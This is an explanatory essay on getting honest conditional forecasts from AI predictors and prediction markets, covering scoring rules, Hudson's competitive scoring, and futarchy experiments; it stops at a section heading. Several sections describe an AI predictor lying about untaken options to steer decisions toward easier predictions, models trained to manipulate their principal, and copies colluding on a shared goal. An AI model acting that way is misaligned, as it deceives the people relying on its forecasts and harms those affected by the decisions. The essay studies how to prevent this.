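If an AI forecasts what will happen when nobody reads its forecast, doctors in the intensive-care unit can learn that their patients have a 90% chance of dying without extra care, but not how much the care would help. The doctors can instead ask two conditional questions, how likely death is with the extra care and how likely it is without it. The honest answers, 20% and 90%, show that they should give the extra care.

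Conditioning also seems to remove the predictor's influence. The forecast changes a patient's risk only by changing what the doctors do, so once the question specifies what they do, the risk is the same whatever the predictor reports. This works only if the conditions cover everyone's reactions to the forecast. If a central bank asks how a loan would affect the chance of a bank run, and newspapers print the answer, depositors will react to it whether or not the central bank lends.

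### How influence returns through the choice

The unit can only score the answer for the option it chooses, because it never observes what would have happened under the other one. A predictor can therefore lie about an option without being caught, as long as the lie keeps the unit from choosing it. Hudson shows this with the intensive-care example, and the table adds the expected Brier penalties.

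| Question and report | Extra care? | Actual chance of death | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question: 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| Conditional questions, honest: 90% without care, 20% with it | Yes | 20% | 0.16 |
| Conditional questions, false: 90% without care, 95% with it | No | 90% | 0.09 |

The predictor does best by claiming that the extra care would make things worse. Its forecast for untreated patients is exactly right, so its record looks excellent, but just as many patients die as when it is asked the plain question.

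The predictor benefits from lying only because the worse option is more predictable. If the extra care reduced the risk to 5%, the honest answers would have an expected penalty of about 0.05, and the predictor would have no reason to lie.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can solve this problem for a single predictor if the principal always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the principal does not have to say which ones it wants. In their example, option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has a 25% chance. If the predictor reports both honestly, the principal chooses A, and the expected logarithmic score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. If the predictor falsely gives A a 20% chance but reports B honestly, the principal chooses B, and the expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

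The same lie works under every symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule. The bowl-shaped curve G is lowest at 50% for these rules, so an honest forecast of 25% always has a higher expected score than an honest one of 50%.

Markets have a similar problem. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999, with a separate market for each option and no payments in the markets for options not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, consider a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 33%. Each trader earns the amount by which its forecast improves on the previous one. If the last trader is honest, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because it did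 not change that forecast. If it claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company chooses solar. The trader then expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast, and the company has made the worse investment. (Real conditional markets also face confounding, because the reasons for a decision may themselves be related to the outcome.)

### Choosing at random

The principal can make honesty the predictor's best strategy by sometimes taking an option at random. For example, it could take the option with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time, then divide the predictor's score by the probability of the option it took. The forecast for the rare option is scored only 1% of the time, but its score is multiplied by 100, so on average it counts as much as if that option were certain to be taken.

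On average, the predictor receives the sum of its scores for both forecasts, whichever option the principal prefers. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest predictor's expected total is −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. If the predictor instead gives A a 20% chance, its expected score for that forecast falls to −0.916 and its total to −1.479. It gains nothing from changing the principal's choice, so it has no reason to lie.

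Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others. To prevent this, the assistant must give every question some chance of being graded and give more weight to those that are rarely picked.

They also prove that a decision market needs every option to have some chance of being taken. Suppose two traders disagree only about an option that the principal will never take. Any given report then has the same expected score for both traders, so no scoring rule can give each of them a reason to report its own belief.

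This makes the method harmful when an option is bad. Withholding the extra care from 1% of the intensive-care unit's patients would cause as many deaths as hiding 1% of the forecasts. The unit could lower the probability, but it would then have to multiply the rare scores by more. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) proves that the principal's largest possible loss grows without limit as the probability of any option approaches zero. For example, if an ordinary score could cost the principal at most $1 and its budget is $1,000, it cannot give any option a probability below 1 in 1,000. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) suggests having an insurer take on this financial risk, but the insurer could not take on the risk to patients.

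The principal can set the probabilities after it sees the forecasts, as long as none of them is zero and the predictor believes that none will be. Hudson doubts that people can commit to this when an option is terrible. If the predictor expects doctors to overrule a random draw that denies a patient care, it can once again safely lie about the care. Rarely taken options also slow learning, just as rarely hidden forecasts do.

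### Paying for good outcomes

A principal that knows what it wants can pay for results instead of accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the energy company ask one expert to recommend an investment and pay that expert a percentage of the profit. The expert then has a reason to recommend the most profitable investment, and the company can always follow the advice. In the hospital example, a predictor paid $1 for each survivor earns an average of 80 cents per patient if it recommends the extra care and 10 cents if it does not.

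In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study such payments when the principal never learns what information the expert could have obtained or what it cost. They look for the payment scheme that minimizes the principal's worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result. Hudson describes their 2020 result as showing that the principal can get the best action by letting the expert choose and paying it in proportion to how much the principal values the outcome.

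When there are only two outcomes, a single payment rule can elicit both the best option and an honest forecast for it. If the predictor reports a survival chance of p for the option the hospital takes, the hospital pays it 2p − p² if the patient survives and charges it p² if the patient dies. If the true chance is q, the expected payment is q² − (p − q)². The first term rewards a higher chance of survival, and the second penalises inaccuracy. An honest predictor expects 0.64 if the hospital gives the care and 0.01 if it doesn't, so it has no reason to argue against the care. Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result does not apply, because this rule favours one of the outcomes.

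With three or more outcomes, the hospital learns less from a predictor paid this way. Suppose the hospital values full recovery at 1, survival with a disability at 0.5 and death at 0. It then considers certain disability as good as an even chance of recovery or death. The predictor will always recommend the better option only if its expected payment depends solely on the expected value to the hospital, so it has no reason to reveal which of these two prospects the patient faces. The hospital could ask a second predictor to forecast the outcomes of the recommended treatment, and score that forecast with an ordinary proper scoring rule. The second predictor does not affect the choice, so it has no reason to lie, even if the two predictors know different things.

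Chen and colleagues prove that a recommendation scheme exists only if the principal's preferences have a suitable convex form. Anyone who maximizes an expected value meets this condition, but a hospital that would rather draw lots between two patients than choose either of them fails it, because the hospital prefers a mixture of two options to either option alone.

The larger difficulty is putting a value on every outcome. If the hospital counts everyone who leaves alive as a survivor, the predictor could gain by recommending that dying patients go home early. Hudson considers it hard to specify a full set of values in advance. He also notes that rewarding the predictor by results can fail if an outcome changes what the principal values or the principal's ability to report it.

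### Compensating a predictor with a stake

A predictor may also care about the decision for reasons unrelated to its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must choose between a park and a private banquet hall for a ceremony. The mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the owner of the hall.

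Suppose the mayor will choose the hall if the forecaster reports a chance of rain above 40%, and the forecaster gains $20 if the hall is chosen. The mayor pays the forecaster $100 minus 100 times the Brier penalty. If the forecaster believes the chance is 35% but reports 41%, its expected payment falls by 36 cents, but it gains $20. The mayor can remove this incentive by paying an extra $20 whenever the ceremony takes place in the park. The forecaster then gets the same benefit from either decision and does best by reporting its true belief.

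The mayor has to know how much the forecaster would gain. If the hall is really worth $24 to the forecaster, $4 of the incentive remains. A misreport of d costs the forecaster 100d² dollars, so one whose belief is between 20% and 40% would still gain by reporting just over 40%. If the mayor made the accuracy payments 100 times larger, only a forecaster whose belief is between 38% and 40% would gain by misreporting. Boutilier proves general limits on the incentive to lie, the size of the lie and the harm to the decision. The limits are tighter when the score falls more steeply with error, and this steepness matters most near the thresholds where the decision changes. If the forecaster misleads the mayor only in such close cases, the mayor loses little because the two venues are almost equally good.

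The hospital's decision affects the outcome, whereas the decision in Boutilier's model does not affect the weather. The predictor's stake in the hospital's decision also comes from the score itself. If the hospital gives the extra care, an honest predictor's expected penalty rises from 0.09 to 0.16. The hospital could compensate the predictor with 0.07 points, but it would already need to know both risks to calculate this figure.

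### Setting two predictors against each other

Hudson's solution uses a second predictor's score as the compensation. The hospital asks both predictors for both conditional forecasts, chooses an option, and rewards each predictor with its own score minus the other's. If the chosen option makes the outcome hard to predict, both scores fall by the same amount, so the difference doesn't change.

With more than two predictors, the rule is

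score of predictor i = s(i) − the average of s(j) over all the other predictors j,

where s is any symmetric, strictly proper score for the forecast about the option that the principal took. The scores always add up to zero. Each predictor treats its rivals' forecasts as fixed, so the best forecast for any given option is the honest one.

The principal also needs a rule for choosing when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, it believes the most favourable forecast for each option and takes the option whose forecast is best. Two cases from the hospital show why predictors do not keep lying under this rule.

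Suppose both predictors falsely forecast that 95% of patients would die with the extra care. The hospital withholds it, and both predictors score zero. If one switches to the honest figure of 20%, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast and gives the care. On average, the honest predictor then beats its rival by (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.56 points.

Suppose both predictors falsely say that only 10% of patients would die without the care. The hospital again withholds it. If one predictor switches to the honest figure of 90%, the hospital still believes the other, so the decision doesn't change. But the honest predictor now wins by (0.90 − 0.10)² = 0.64 points on average.

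The general proof follows the same steps. With two predictors, either one can guarantee itself a score of zero by copying the other. In an equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its report alone, and since the scores add up to zero, both must expect zero. If lies led the principal to a worse option, at least one predictor could expect a positive score by becoming honest, so the situation would not be an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium with two or more predictors, the principal takes the best option and all the predictors report honestly about it.

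With exactly two predictors, a principal that finds it hard to ignore the less favourable forecasts can instead use the average forecast for each option, provided that it maximizes expected utility. With three or more, one honest predictor may be unable to shift the average enough to change the decision. Hudson shows that averaging still works if predictors can act in groups, because all but one of them can cooperate to profit from the remaining predictor's error.

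Hudson also proves that this is essentially the only symmetric scoring rule that works. Each predictor's score must be its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, though the principal may add an amount that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Developers are therefore unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

### Forecasts for options not taken

The competition does not directly reward honesty about options that the principal rejects. A predictor has no reason to lie about them, but it also loses nothing if it does. A very large lie can be risky, because a rival could make the rejected option look attractive, get the principal to take it and profit from the liar's error. This risk gives little protection in the hospital example. Under the logarithmic rule, a rival would profit from this strategy only if the liar put the risk without care above about 99.99996%. Under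 the Brier rule, a rival would never profit from it when the lie exaggerates the danger.

A principal could reward honesty about every option by always choosing one on which the predictors disagree. But a hospital following this rule would have to withhold treatment if the predictors agreed about treated patients and their forecasts for untreated patients differed by a hundredth of a percentage point.

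A safer method is to choose at random among several acceptable options. Hudson proves that, under mild conditions on how the principal randomizes, every option with some chance of being chosen gets an honest forecast. The hospital could randomize between two good treatments without withholding care. With a single predictor, Chen and colleagues' method would generally require the hospital to include the bad option too. Honest forecasts for untaken actions would help train an AI system that proposes many actions, since a developer can often try only one and must judge the others by their predicted results.

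### Searching through many options

If the options are vague, the predictor can still influence the outcome. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. The predictor could steer the diner towards a cheap meal by predicting that they won't enjoy it. More detailed options leave less room for this, but there may be thousands of them.

The principal can search such a list by repeatedly dividing it in half. Suppose a hospital has four treatments, with death rates of 90%, 20%, 40% and 35%. It first asks what the death rate will be if it continues the search with the first two treatments, and what it will be if it continues with the last two. Honest forecasts take into account that the hospital will later pick the better treatment from whichever pair it keeps, so they are 20% and 35%. The hospital keeps the first pair and then compares its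 two treatments. With 1,024 treatments, it would need only ten comparisons.

The predictors have no reason to steer the search towards easier questions, because both expect a score of zero at every later step, whichever half the principal keeps. A single predictor with an ordinary score could gain by avoiding a hard follow-up question, as in the earlier example of a bank run.

The hospital can choose a treatment with a single comparison. It first asks one predictor which treatment the hospital will end up choosing, and rewards a correct answer separately from the competition. It then asks the competing predictors to compare that treatment with the best of the other treatments. If the first answer was wrong, the comparison reveals the error and the first predictor loses its reward. But each forecast must still be simple enough to compare with another, so the hospital may have to group outcomes.

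### What happened in a toy world

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables that described the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. The simulated principal had random preferences and was more likely to take actions that looked better, but every action had some chance of being taken.

Hudson trained models to predict the outcomes and deliberately let the training reward them for influencing the principal's choice. Without competition, the models became the most accurate about the actions the principal took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. A model with a poor forecast for some action could raise its score by making that action look unattractive, so training pushed it to do this instead of correcting the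 forecast.

The models trained with competition kept improving on both measures of accuracy, and so did the principal's results. Hudson tried two versions of the competition. In one, a model competed against a frozen copy of itself that gave identical forecasts. In the other, training randomly switched off parts of the model to produce two slightly different forecasts. Both versions did significantly better than training without competition.

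A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Competition between slightly different forecasters removed this behaviour faster and more fully than training with a stop-gradient, which gives a model no credit for influencing the principal's choice. Competition against a frozen copy did about as well as the stop-gradient. A model and its identical copy have the same score for every action, so changing the principal's choice cannot improve the model's score relative to the copy's. Training therefore rewards only more accurate forecasts, as it does with a stop-gradient.

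The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier rule, averaged the forecasts, added more predictors, trained the models on historical data first, or limited the principal to actions that looked better than the median. All of these tests used the same kind of small artificial world, and none showed how competition would affect a predictor that deliberately searches for the best-scoring answer. Competition would matter most for that kind of predictor, because a stop-gradient already removes the incentive for a model that learns only by gradient descent.

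### When one predictor knows more than the other

Hudson's proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities for every option. If one of them is mistaken, its rival may gain by leading the principal towards the mistake.

Suppose both predictors know that 20% of patients would die with the extra care. One wrongly believes that only 10% would die without it, while the other knows that 90% would. If the hospital believes the most favourable forecast for each option, it withholds the care. The better-informed predictor reports honestly, expects to win by 0.64 points and has no reason to save the patients.

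Averaging the forecasts gives the better-informed predictor a reason to lie. If it is honest, the average forecast is that 50% would die without the care and 20% with it, so the hospital gives the care and both predictors score zero. But it can falsely report that 85% would die with the care. The average then rises to 52.5%, the hospital withholds the care, and the better-informed predictor again expects to win by 0.64 points. Nobody discovers the lie because it is about the option the hospital rejected.

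Hudson leaves this problem open. Two copies of the same model, given the same information, would at least have the same beliefs, so neither would have an advantage if both were wrong about an option. Their honest forecasts would still be wrong and could lead the hospital to make a bad decision, but neither copy could gain by causing it.

Copies create a different problem if they reason about each other. The proof requires each predictor to treat its rival's forecast as fixed. If a copy instead expects the other to match its answer, it expects to score zero whatever it reports. Honesty then scores no better than lying, and a slight preference for one outcome could decide what both copies report. Freezing one copy during training fixes its answers, but does not determine how the copies will reason after training.

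The same is true if a developer rewards the two copies for their combined score, because that score is always zero. Two predictors cannot gain points by colluding, since one can win points only if the other loses them. But if they share a goal outside the competition, such as keeping the hospital's costs down, they could agree to say that the care is useless. Each could gain 0.56 points by breaking the agreement, but would do so only if it cared more about its own score than about the shared goal.

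## Conditional prediction markets in practice

Traders have bet on conditional questions for years, and their markets can mislead a principal even when every trader is honest. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. A conditional market also refunds buyers if a stated condition is not met. Suppose the event is a run on a bank this year, and the condition is that the central bank lends to it. If the central bank lends, the contract pays $1 for a run and nothing otherwise. If it does not lend, buyers get their money back. A second market covers the case in which the central bank does not lend, and the difference between the two prices looks like the loan's effect on the chance of a run.

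In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson recalls that on 25 April 1996 he first posted the idea of using conditional market prices to make decisions, before proposing decision markets in 1999. He later proposed a form of government based on these markets, which he called futarchy. In his manifesto *Futarchy*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, perhaps GDP adjusted for health, leisure and inequality. Traders bet on the measure's future value if a policy passes and if it does not, and the policy becomes law when the estimate is clearly higher with the policy than without it.

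Hanson argues that speculation pays anyone who spots an error to correct it. He points out that betting markets have predicted US elections better than opinion polls, and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts. The prices in those markets did not decide anything, however, and a later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that their accuracy does not carry over to markets used to choose the policy that traders are betting on.

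### A harmless loan that looks harmful

Suppose the central bank's loan does not change the chance of a run, which is 5% in calm times and 50% in bad times. Unlike traders, the central bank can see the bank's confidential accounts, and it lends in 10% of calm cases and 90% of bad ones. The table shows 1,000 such cases.

| | Loans | Runs after a loan | Refusals | Runs after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
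| Calm times | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
| Bad times | 180 | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| All cases | 260 | 94 (36%) | 740 | 46 (6%) |

The loan market should settle at 36 cents and the refusal market at 6 cents. Both prices are correct in the sense that a trader who bet against either would lose money on average. But the chance of a run would be 14% whether the central bank always lent or never did, so a bank that read these prices as the effects of its choice would wrongly conclude that lending makes a run six times as likely.

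Even a loan that halved the chance of a run could look harmful, because the loan market would settle at 18 cents, about three times the refusal price.

Statisticians write P(run | loan) for the chance of a run given that a loan occurs, and P(run | do(loan)) for the chance of a run if someone intervenes to make the loan happen. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that conditional markets estimate the first probability, while a principal making a decision needs the second. Dynomight credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with the first general statement of the problem.

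Dynomight's main example comes from Manifold, a site where users bet mostly with play money. Traders put the chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and other prices on the site implied 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thinks the obvious explanation, that NATO and Russian planes might clash, is probably right. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than outsiders had thought, and therefore more likely to take other risks. The prices do not show how much of the gap comes from each effect.

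Careful timing removes only part of the problem. If boards tend to fire chief executives after the share price falls, a market may make firing look bad for the share price. Traders can avoid this by betting on the price in two years, conditional on a firing next month. But suppose there are rumours that a company's new owner hates the chief executive and would wreck the company out of spite. A firing would make the rumours more credible and lower the expected share price, even if the chief executive was terrible.

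Hanson agrees that this bias exists and says he has discussed it since 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that it arises only when the decision depends on information that the prices do not reflect. The bank example supports this, because if traders could see the accounts, both contracts would cost 5 cents in calm times and 50 cents in bad times. Hanson therefore recommends that deciders publish what they know, or that people with inside information be free to trade. He also considers the problem rare, based on a chief-executive example that he worked through under many assumed correlations. These calculations do not show how often the bias affects real decisions.

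### When the price makes the decision

Hanson's other remedy is to let the market decide directly, which leaves the decider no room to use private information. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), Dynomight replied that this does not solve the problem either. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. If the seller first scans the coin and refunds everyone unless heads is more likely than tails, the contract is worth 60 cents, because only the 60% coin is ever flipped. Dynomight argues that a market that allows the flip only above a certain price acts as a cruder scanner, since other traders may know more about the coin.

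The bias can also change which option looks best. Suppose traders bet on whether each of two coins will land heads, and only the coin with the higher price is flipped. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. If traders will learn which kind B is before the coin is chosen, buyers of B get a refund if it always lands tails and $1 if it always lands heads, so they should be willing to pay almost $1. Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up this market and had the answer revealed 24 hours before the close. Traders pushed B up to 90%, according to the site's newsletter (*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*).

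Bailey's prices were accurate by the time the market closed, so they would not have caused a bad choice. Dynomight then proposed a version in which the bias lasts until the end. Each day, there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes immediately and an equal chance that the truth about B comes out. Before either happens, a contract on B is worth about 74 cents, so the market may flip B even though A is slightly better. If B had only a 50% chance of being good, the contract would still be worth 67 cents, and the market would choose B even though A was ten percentage points better.

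In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are badly biased. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. The principal can avoid this by announcing when they will decide and using prices from just before then. If the timing is open, the principal can hold a market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. When the truth about coin B is due tomorrow, waiting gives an 84% chance of heads, so traders should price it above either coin.

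A commenter on Dynomight's essay made a related point about unlikely options. Suppose a market chooses between cancer treatments, and there is a 1% chance that test results will show amputation to be best. Traders can safely overpay for amputation contracts, because they will almost certainly get a refund. But if their bids are about to make the market choose amputation before the results arrive, they have reason to sell. The market may therefore pick the right treatment even though its prices for the others are poor estimates of their effects.

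Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix a market that always cancels bets below some price. Two traders may agree about everything that happens when the bet goes ahead but disagree about what would happen in the cases where it is cancelled. They expect the same payout from any given bid, so their bids cannot reveal their disagreement about the option's value. The proof does not cover the fix that Chen and colleagues studied, in which the market sometimes takes an option at random.

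Hanson proposes that the principal randomly refuse 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, which sacrifices little and is usually less dangerous than imposing changes it would have rejected. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the random draw, and in the bank example they would. Refusing 5% of the 260 loans adds only 13 cases to the 740 existing refusals, so the refusal price rises only from 6.2 to 6.7 cents. If bets on refusal count only when the draw blocks a loan, the refusal price is 36 cents, the same as in the loan market, and the principal can see that the loan makes no difference.

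Dynomight is right about the bias in markets that advise someone who knows more than the traders or will learn more before acting, but Hanson is right that the bias disappears if the final price determines the decision at a known time. That requires a decision-maker who will follow the price regardless of any later information, and traders who have enough reason to correct the price before the decision.

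### The grant experiments

Optimism, an organisation that runs a family of connected blockchains, compared a futarchy market with its usual grants committee in 2025. Each chose five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The grants were meant to increase users' deposits in the projects on those blockchains. Forecasters bet play tokens on how much each project's deposits would grow over 84 days if it received a grant. Optimism promised rewards to the best forecasters, but nobody could lose real money.

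Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* (2025) reports 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades, after excluding 4,122 suspected bots. The market and the committee both selected two of the same projects. The market's other three choices gained about $32.5 million more in deposits than the committee's, mainly because of one project that the committee had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market also chose the worst performer of all the selected projects.

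The forecasts were far too high. Those for the market's five choices added up to $239 million, while the actual gain was about $31 million. The market's top choice, Rocket Pool, had a forecast of $59 million and ended with no deposits on the relevant blockchains. Optimism suggests several causes: forecasters risked no real money by exaggerating, projects had a reason to inflate forecasts that could win them a grant, and the starting figure of 50 million play tokens may have anchored the forecasts.

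The comparison with the committee is also weak evidence. One participant objected that committee members had received little more than a list of names, and that a random choice of projects would have been a better control. Optimism replied that the committee had been free to run its normal process.

The form of the question was a deeper problem. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* distinguishes the growth of the chosen projects from the growth that the grants caused. Forecasters were asked to estimate growth "if they receive 100K OP", but not growth without a grant. Suppose one project would gain $50 million with or without the money, and another would gain $20 million with it and nothing without it. Even with perfect forecasts, the grant would go to the first project, where it would have no effect.

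The Uniswap Foundation, which funds work on a crypto exchange, ran a conditional prediction market with real money in July 2025. Traders bet on which of four lending services would attract the most deposits on its Unichain network, and the service with the highest forecast would win a $100,000 grant (Geer, 2025, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*). Morpho won. The Uniswap Foundation (2025) reported about $70,000 of trading, less than the grant, so a competitor could have had good reason to spend money moving the price.

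MetaDAO, a crypto organisation on the Solana blockchain, has gone furthest towards using prices to make decisions. It compares a token's price if a proposal passes with its price if the proposal fails. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a required gap of 3% between the average prices, and notes that minor decisions, such as a change of mascot, do not move the token's price. Any three of six designated key-holders can still cancel a proposal, according to a Blockworks disclosure page. CoinDesk's *MetaDAO Hires Futarchy's Creator Robin Hanson as Adviser* (2025) reported that Hanson had taken a paid role, which gives him an interest in the project's success.

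MetaDAO hosted six token launches in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in each earlier quarter, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. Its revenue then fell by almost 80%, to $556,000, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*. These figures are weak evidence of the quality of MetaDAO's decisions, because nobody can observe what a token would have been worth if the market had decided the other way.

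A game on Manifold gave a clearer result. Traders played best-of-seven rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who fixed each move before the market opened. At a set time, Manifold played the move with the highest price, and the traders won 4–3. This design met Hanson's conditions because prices determined the move at a known time. But random play would win such a match half the time, so the win is very weak evidence that the market worked.

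### Thin trading and cheap manipulation

Traders have little reason to correct a price when they will probably get a refund. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a trader is sure it is worth 80. If the condition has a 5% chance of being met, the expected profit is 1.5 cents. A savings account that pays 4% would earn 2 cents on the same money in a year, so if the bet ties up the money for that long, the trader does better to leave the 30-cent error alone. Randomised decisions make this worse, because bets that count only after a rare draw are nearly always refunded. MetaDAO tries to counter thin trading by lending its decision markets part of the money that supports ordinary trading in a token.

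When few people trade, small bets can have lasting effects on prices. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) studied 817 Manifold markets, randomly raising the price by 5 percentage points in some, lowering it by 5 points in others and leaving the rest alone. They included only markets they could move for the equivalent of $2 or less. The 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

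Manipulation had less effect in markets with more traders, more activity, or a matching forecast on another site. A follow-up in markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars gave broadly similar results. The markets were mostly small, averaging 27 traders, so the findings may not apply to the busiest questions on Polymarket, a betting site with about $7 billion of trading in 2024. But a conditional market on an obscure policy is likely to resemble these small markets, and moving its price by 5 points could reverse a close decision.

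Refunds also make it cheap to block a proposal. A manipulator who wants the central bank to refuse a loan can go to the market conditional on the loan and buy contracts that pay out if there is a run, which makes lending look dangerous. If the central bank refuses, the manipulator gets the money back, so the manipulator can lose money only if the loan goes ahead. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes the opposite kind of attack, in which someone submits a worthless proposal and raises the token's price in the market conditional on its passing. It concludes that such systems still need human reviewers.

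### Putting the question to an AI

A single AI predictor has no capital tied up and can forecast an unlikely option as easily as a likely one. But the question "if the central bank lends, how likely is a run?" is as ambiguous for an AI as for a market. The table shows how the wording changes the honest answers in the bank example.

| What the principal asks the predictor to suppose | Chance of a run with a loan | Chance with a refusal |
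|---|---|---|
| The news reports that the central bank has lent, or has refused | 36% | 6% |
| A lottery that ignores the bank's condition determines whether it gets a loan | 14% | 14% |
| The accounts show bad times, and the central bank then lends or refuses | 50% | 50% |
| The central bank has decided to lend, and a lottery either lets the loan through or blocks it | 36% | 36% |

The first wording is about an observation and suits a depositor waiting for the news. The second is about an intervention and suits a principal choosing a general policy. The third is best for a decision about one bank, because it gives the predictor the same information as the decider. The last shows whether the loans the central bank actually makes help.

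The scoring has to match the wording of the question. If the principal asks about a lottery but scores the answer on ordinary loans, the predictor does best by answering 36%, and training will teach it to disregard the lottery. Only decisions actually made at random can test the answer directly. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* reports a small test of this kind, which opened Manifold markets on randomised self-experiments and then ran two of the experiments, on vitamin D and a time-management method. It acknowledges that two results are far too few for the calculation in its title.

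A predictor may also draw conclusions from the fact that someone asked. If a central bank asks about an emergency loan to a bank only when it is worried about that bank, the predictor may infer that the bank is in trouble. The central bank can reduce this effect by asking the same question about every bank on a fixed schedule and disclosing what it knows. It should then decide straight away, and ask again if it learns something new.

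Some decisions, such as who wins an election, cannot be randomised. Dynomight reports that Hanson suggested a market on the risk of war under each candidate, in which bets count only if the vote is almost tied. The winner is then close to random, so the result reveals little about whether voters already feared a war. A principal could include the same condition in a question to an AI. The answer might still mislead if a narrow result had effects of its own, such as riots that would follow one candidate's narrow defeat but not a clear one.

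## Information lost when events are asked about separately

A principal with several worries can ask a separate yes-or-no question about each. Yes-or-no questions allow the best guarantee of honesty when a forecast has influence, and they are easy to score. But even honest answers leave out how likely the events are to happen together.

A hypothetical chemical plant has two safeguards against high pressure, a relief valve and an automatic shutdown. A predictor correctly reports that each has a 10% chance of failing in the next emergency. If both fail, an explosion will cost the operator $100 million. The operator could spend $2 million on a backup that would certainly prevent the explosion. The backup is worth buying if the chance that both safeguards fail is above 2%.

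| How the failures are related | Chance that both fail | Expected loss | Buy the backup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 0% | $0 | No |
| They are independent | 1% | $1 million | No |
| A shared power supply causes some of them | 5.5% | $5.5 million | Yes |
| They always happen together | 10% | $10 million | Yes |

The predictor's two answers are correct in every row. Multiplying them gives 1%, which is the correct probability that both failures occur only if the failures are independent.

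If two events have probabilities p and q, the chance that both happen lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). The upper limit holds because both events together cannot be likelier than the less likely one alone. The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one event happens, which is p + q minus the chance that both do, cannot exceed 100%. If the safeguards failed in 80% and 70% of emergencies, both would fail in at least half of them. For rare failures the lower limit is zero, so the separate answers rule out very little.

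Forecasting each safeguard's failure separately leaves out how likely the safeguards are to fail together, and this omission matters more as safeguards are added. If three safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

For some decisions, the separate answers are enough. If each failed safeguard costs $50,000 to repair, the expected repair bill is $10,000 in every row of the table, because the average of a sum does not depend on how its parts are related.

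### Counting the missing figures

Two yes-or-no events can combine in four ways. The probabilities of these combinations add up to 100%, so three figures are enough to work out all four. The operator already has two and needs only one more, such as the chance that the shutdown fails if the valve fails. With the shared power supply, that chance is 55%. The valve has a 10% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 10% × 55% = 5.5%.

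The operator could also ask for one marginal probability and two conditional ones. The valve has a 10% chance of failing, and the shutdown has a 55% chance of failing if the valve fails and a 5% chance if the valve works. These three probabilities determine the whole joint distribution.

| | Shutdown fails | Shutdown works |
|---|---|---|
| Valve fails | 10% × 55% = 5.5% | 10% × 45% = 4.5% |
| Valve works | 90% × 5% = 4.5% | 90% × 95% = 85.5% |

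The first column adds up to 10%, so the operator does not have to ask about the shutdown on its own. (Under the logarithmic rule, the three questions also give the same total score as a single question about the four combinations.)

As with the central bank's loans, these conditional answers describe what an event reveals, not what it causes. If the operator took the valve out for maintenance, the shutdown would still have a 10% chance of failing.

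The number of missing figures grows quickly with the number of events.

| Yes-or-no events | Figures from separate questions | Figures if the principal also asks about every pair | Figures in the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,275 | about 10^15 |

For ten events, separate questions leave 1,013 figures unknown. The last row matches an example in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008), where each event is a candidate's victory in one of the 50 US states.

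### Events that are independent only in pairs

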